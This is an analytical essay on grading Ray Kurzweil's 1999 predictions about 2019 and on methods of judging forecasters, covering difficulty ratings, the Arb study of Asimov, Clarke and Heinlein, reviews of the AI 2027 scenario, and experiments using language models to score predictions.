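The prediction about artificial companions has improved the most since 2019. *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*, a forum post, quotes his claim that people are "beginning to have relationships" with simulated characters as teachers, caretakers, companions or lovers. There were a few such programs in 2019, but chatbots now hold long, fluent conversations, and millions of people use them for company or tutoring. The claim is now true, because Kurzweil wrote "beginning", which requires only a minority of people to have such relationships.

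Statement 18, that most computing goes to neural nets and genetic algorithms, is half right. Neural nets have become the basis of nearly all leading AI systems and run on enormous numbers of specialised chips. They may well account for most of the world's calculations by now, depending on how one counts the billions of phones and laptops that are idle most of the time. Genetic algorithms have remained a niche method. Luu marked a weaker version of this prediction false because of the word "and", but a 1999 prediction about neural nets alone would have held up very well.

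Kurzweil also predicted that people would interact with computers mostly through gestures and spoken conversation. Luu marked this false in 2022 because speech and gestures had not replaced keyboards. Talking to a computer works far better now than in 2019, but people still do most of their writing by typing. A generous assessor could count taps and swipes on a phone as gestures, which would make the prediction look much more accurate.

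There has been less progress toward the hardware predictions. Statement 17 is that nanotube lattices are a prevalent form of circuitry. In 2019 researchers announced a working carbon nanotube microprocessor, and PBS's *A microprocessor made of carbon nanotubes says, “Hello, World!”* reported that such chips could in principle run three times as fast as silicon ones on a third of the energy. Nanotube transistors had existed for more than two decades by then but were still very hard to make. In July 2026 the *Publications* page of a Harvard chip-design group still described the techniques as being transferred to high-volume factories. Nanotube chips may eventually become common, but they would have to spread extraordinarily fast to be prevalent by 2029.

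The all-enveloping simulation of touch predicted in statement 59 isn't close to being achieved either. Headsets can show a convincing scene, but simulated touch mostly comes from vibrating controllers or gloves that few people own. Four of the five unanimous failures in the 2020 grading rely on this technology or on three-dimensional displays, and those four still don't describe ordinary life.

Life expectancy is the clearest case of a prediction that was wrong, not just early. Kurzweil expected it to be over 100 years in 2019, but it was 78.9 years in the United States, according to *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019*. Luu calculated that American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year when Kurzweil was making such forecasts. At that rate, closing the 21-year gap would take more than a century.

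## What the grading says about forecasting technology

### How hard were the predictions?

Armstrong ended his 2020 results by saying he strongly suspected that most people's 1999 predictions about 2019 "would have been a lot worse" than Kurzweil's. He may be right, but he had no second set of predictions from 1999 for the same assessors to grade. Without one, it is hard to judge whether a 24% share of favourable grades is a good result, because that depends on how difficult the predictions were.

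This problem had come up in 2013, when a reader asked what success rate a forecaster would get by chance. Armstrong replied in the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil* that the predictions were too varied and ambiguous to work that out. He still thought even 30% was much better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions. Another reader thought chance was the wrong standard, because random predictions would include the Earth leaving its orbit and anybody could do better. This reader thought the right test was whether Kurzweil "did significantly better than I would have".

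The 2020 grades show how misleading a hit rate can be on its own. A sceptic who had negated every sentence in Kurzweil's chapter in 1999 would have received roughly 67% favourable grades and 24% unfavourable ones, the reverse of Kurzweil's result. But readers would have learned little about 2019 from a list of very safe predictions, such as that phone calls would not routinely include three-dimensional images.

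Easy predictions have the same effect on a smaller scale. One reader warned that a forecaster who makes many of them can "juice" the overall score even if most of the surprising predictions fail. For 2009, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be "predominantly conventional". An assessor uneasily marked the first sentence false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil one success out of two even though the only new thing he predicted was wrong. Some readers wanted to count the pair as a single prediction because the second sentence merely clarifies the first. Another pointed out that "A, though B" asserts both A and B. That is logically correct, but the second sentence shows almost no foresight, because local roads were already conventional in 1999.

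Linked predictions, such as Kurzweil's many claims about direct-eye displays, mostly succeed or fail together, so they can push the score up or down. His 105 statements therefore provide far fewer than 105 independent tests.

Rating the difficulty of each prediction would help, but people are bad at doing this once the outcome is known. Two readers argued about whether Kurzweil deserved any credit for foreseeing China's economic rise. One called the rise obvious, because by 1999 China's economy was already the world's seventh largest and the fastest growing of the top seven. The other replied that Japan's boom had also seemed permanent before it ended, and challenged the first reader to bet on China's next decade. The first reader expected the growth to continue but would not bet on an exact rate.

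Comparing Kurzweil with other forecasters of his time would depend less on hindsight. A prediction that most experts also made in 1999 was probably easy. But many old web pages have disappeared, and people who were wrong about China rarely cite what they wrote in 1999, so the surviving forecasts are probably better than the typical ones.

A cleaner method is to ask non-experts in advance which predictions they accept, then compare their record with the forecaster's. One reader had accidentally done something like this in high school by noting agreements and disagreements in the margins of Kurzweil's book. Another objected that judging a prediction is much easier than thinking of it.

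Other proposals dealt with bias in the graders. A reader of Armstrong's 2012 sample suggested using graders who did not know whose predictions they were reading, and showing some of them the opposite of what Kurzweil wrote. If 45% of one group accepted that a technology is ubiquitous and 70% of the other group accepted that it is not, the total of 115% would mean that the graders were too willing to agree with whatever they read. The reader expected a total above 100%, because experiments with horoscopes have found the same tendency. This control would have been a good addition in 2020, but it measures the graders' leniency, and perfectly fair graders would still give full marks to a trivial prediction.

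### Two verdicts on Kurzweil

Karnofsky wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) to answer people who doubt that anyone can say anything useful about the long-run future. He rated Kurzweil "mediocre" to "fine" because he thought Kurzweil was too aggressive overall but had some notable hits. His main evidence about futurists in general was a study of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein that he had requested from Arb Research. Arb searched 475 files of the three writers' non-fiction, about a third of what they wrote, and scored every prediction it found.

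Arb also rated difficulty, from 1 for things that people already generally knew to 5 for prescient claims with no trend behind them. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | All correct | Correct on technology alone | Correct on difficult predictions (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
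| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

The difficulty ratings matter most for Heinlein. His overall success rate is about two-thirds of Clarke's, but nearly all his successes were easy predictions, such as that nobody would invent time travel. However, the ratings are judgements made decades after the predictions, and Karnofsky disagreed when Arb lowered the rating of one of Clarke's predictions from 4 to 3.

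Arb's percentages exclude ambiguous predictions and near misses, so the nearest equivalent for Kurzweil counts only the "True" and "False" grades. These were 27% and 32% of the total in the 2013 grading, a rate of 27/59, or 46%. In the 2020 grading they were 12% and 52%, a rate of 12/64, or 19%. By this measure, Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 did about as well as Asimov's and Clarke's, but his predictions for 2019 did worse than Heinlein's. The comparison is rough because Kurzweil's figures are shares of grades, not of predictions, and he was looking only ten and twenty years ahead. Even so, "fine" seems fair for his first set of predictions. "Mediocre" seems generous for the second unless it was much harder, and nobody seems to have rated its difficulty.

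Luu's grade of 7%, or four predictions out of 59, was much harsher. Part of the difference comes from the Wikipedia list he graded. In the 2020 grading, the statement about encryption and privacy was the second truest. The Wikipedia list combined the same idea with a claim that cameras monitor public places and workplaces everywhere and record everything permanently, and Luu marked the whole item false. The truest statement, that the underclass would continue as an issue, was missing from the list. The list instead had Kurzweil's claim that the basic needs of the underclass would be met, which Luu also marked false. It also left out some of Kurzweil's other predictions, including his correct 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000 and his incorrect prediction that life expectancy would be over 100 by 2019.

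Luu also read the predictions more strictly and counted near misses as misses. Strictness can change a score, as with Heinlein's prediction that a giant radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first scored this as correct, apparently because of autopilots, then moved it to the ambiguous group after a reader objected. The reader would have called it a complete miss, which would have lowered the score, but Arb's calculation excludes ambiguous predictions.

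This choice cannot explain the whole gap between the novelists and Kurzweil. If every ambiguous prediction and near miss counts as a failure, Asimov still gets 35%, Clarke 40% and Heinlein 28%. Luu also objected to some of the predictions Arb counted as successes, such as one that people "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity, which no outcome could disprove. But he accepted that all three novelists would score well above the futurists he had graded.

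The two sides disagree less about Kurzweil than they seem to. Luu's figure of 7% is within the 2020 grading's range of 3% to 13%, which depends on how true statements are counted. The remaining disagreement is largely about what each side wants from a forecaster. Luu wanted to know whose methods to trust. Karnofsky needed only to show that futurists are not hopeless, and he thought that even a hit rate of about half on hard questions was good enough to take their warnings seriously.

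### Why Kurzweil missed

Luu blamed the low score on Kurzweil's habit of taking an exponential trend, assuming it will speed up, and rounding the evidence to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year. Worldwide, it was actually growing by about 0.3 years per year, mostly because fewer people were dying early, which is weak evidence about how long people can live.

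Luu also thought that Kurzweil knew too little about many of the fields he covered. Around 2000, undergraduate courses taught that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in computer speed, but Kurzweil relied on the curve of past gains and ignored the engineering. Luu contrasted him with people who knew their subject well, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right. Luu admitted that this comparison could be biased, because he had picked Yegge from memory as someone with a good record. Yegge was also mostly looking only five to ten years ahead.

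This explanation works well for chips and life expectancy but less well for speech recognition, a field Kurzweil worked in himself. He founded a company in 1982 to build a typewriter that would take dictation, and he expected to have one by 1985. According to Luu, speech recognition was not accurate enough to be useful, even with major corrections, until about 2013. Expert knowledge could also have made a forecaster too pessimistic. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out around 2020 that live captions and translation apps had become good only in the previous few years, and doubted that anyone extrapolating from 1999 methods would have predicted them.

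### What is possible and what people use

*Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post, suggests another explanation, that futurists have been fairly good at predicting what would become technically possible, but too optimistic about dates and poor at predicting social effects or which products would sell. These were impressions from wide reading of old predictions, not a systematic count, but Arb's figures support them. Excluding the purely technological predictions leaves those about how technology would affect the economy or culture. Asimov got 32% of these right, Clarke 40% and Heinlein 19%, and all three did better on the purely technological ones.

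Remote teaching is the best example among Kurzweil's predictions of how a forecaster can understand a technology and still be wrong about how people will use it. He was wrong about it for 2019, but the technology had barely changed when the pandemic moved lessons online a few months later. One reader of the 2020 results thought that most classes and meetings could have moved online about ten years earlier, but that people hadn't wanted them to.

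Many of Kurzweil's worst failures were predictions about what would be technically possible by 2019. Nobody had built a convincing simulation of touch by then, made nanotube circuits cheap enough to replace silicon, or raised life expectancy to 100, though people would surely have wanted longer lives. Predicting what will become possible may be easier than predicting what people will use, but predicting when is still very hard.

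Kurzweil also made his predictions less likely to come true by adding details. If a prediction has five independent parts, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8^5, or about 33%. He predicted that self-driving cars would depend on networks of sensors and communication devices along the roads. A reader objected in 2012 that the intelligence would be in the cars, and asked why Kurzweil had included the roads. Driverless cars now carry their own sensors and use ordinary roads, so the added detail made the prediction partly wrong rather than just early.

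Details also make a correct prediction more impressive and more useful. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone for "studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books" as well as for seeing the person they called. Karnofsky thought the prediction would have been impressive even in 2004. If Asimov had written only that telephones would improve, he would have been more likely to be right, but readers would have learned little.

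### Measuring speed instead of truth

Some newer reviews try to record how wrong a prediction was. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario for how AI would develop over the following years. Daniel Kokotajlo, an assessor in the 2020 grading, co-wrote it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. A value of 1 means that the two are equal, and 0.5 means that real progress is half as fast.

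This method keeps information that a verdict of true or false would lose. In the scenario, for example, OpenAI reached a value of $500 billion in June 2025, and the actual company got there by October. A strict grader would call this a miss, the same as a prediction that was nowhere near coming true. The best score on a test of programming ability rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 in the scenario, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

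Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. The figure depends on how they combine the results. In the original review, averaging over categories of predictions gave 65%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. Grouping by category stops a large cluster of similar predictions from dominating the score, as Kurzweil's claims about virtual reality could in the 2020 grading. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own predictions, though they published their data and an unflattering score.

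The same approach would distinguish between some of Kurzweil's failures. In 2023, computing power per dollar was about a hundredth of his forecast. That gap is between six and seven doublings, so if his forecast doubled every year, reality was six or seven years behind. Life expectancy, at its old rate of growth, is more than a century behind. The 2020 scale can't show this difference because the worst grade either prediction can get is a 5. But speed makes sense only for things people can measure, so it wouldn't help grade predictions about privacy or the underclass.

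The measured speed of progress can also change quickly. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up its own development enough to put that part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule, based on estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Anyone who had stretched the scenario's dates to match the 65% figure would have expected much slower progress.

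### Most recent forecasts were too slow

Technology forecasts can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, so Kurzweil's overly optimistic record is not a reason to push back the dates in all of them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that most had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

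Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd reported that AI seemed to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

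Todd's forecasts were wrong partly because he set them halfway between a recent fast trend and an older slow one, and the fast trend continued. Kurzweil made the opposite mistake with computer hardware. Neither always trusting exponential trends nor always discounting them would have worked in both cases. The forecast horizon also matters, because errors in a growth rate have much less time to build up in 18 months than in twenty years.

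Todd's results only partly fit the distinction between what is possible and what people use. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. But superforecasters underestimated how much money AI companies would earn, and revenue depends on people using the technology. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Todd thought his own revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, might be too high.

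### Language models as graders

Reviews like these take a lot of work, which is one reason so few forecasters have a record that anyone has checked. Arb's took about eight person-weeks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage tested whether language models could do some of the work. Spicer gave OpenAI's models a newspaper article by Asimov and asked them to find and score its predictions about technology.

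The models found 15 predictions, compared with Arb's 14. Ten of them matched predictions on Arb's list, and seven of those received the same score as Arb's on a three-point scale of right, ambiguous and wrong. Two of the four that the models missed were about space, and Spicer suspected that the models had merged these with similar predictions. Merging could be an advantage when a text makes the same claim several times.

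Agreement of seven out of ten is encouraging but weak evidence. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement was not fully independent, and the results came from one run on one article. Even o1, the more consistent of the two models, found from 12 to 17 predictions on different runs. Current models are far more capable and would probably be more consistent, but Arb's scores are open to dispute, so matching them more closely would not prove that a model was right.

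Spicer did not try to rate the predictions' difficulty, expecting that to be trickier than sorting them by type. *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* set out a plan to automate most of Arb's steps in order to check many more forecasters' records. If the plan works, someone could grade other writers' predictions from the late 1990s alongside Kurzweil's and test Armstrong's suspicion that most of those writers did worse.
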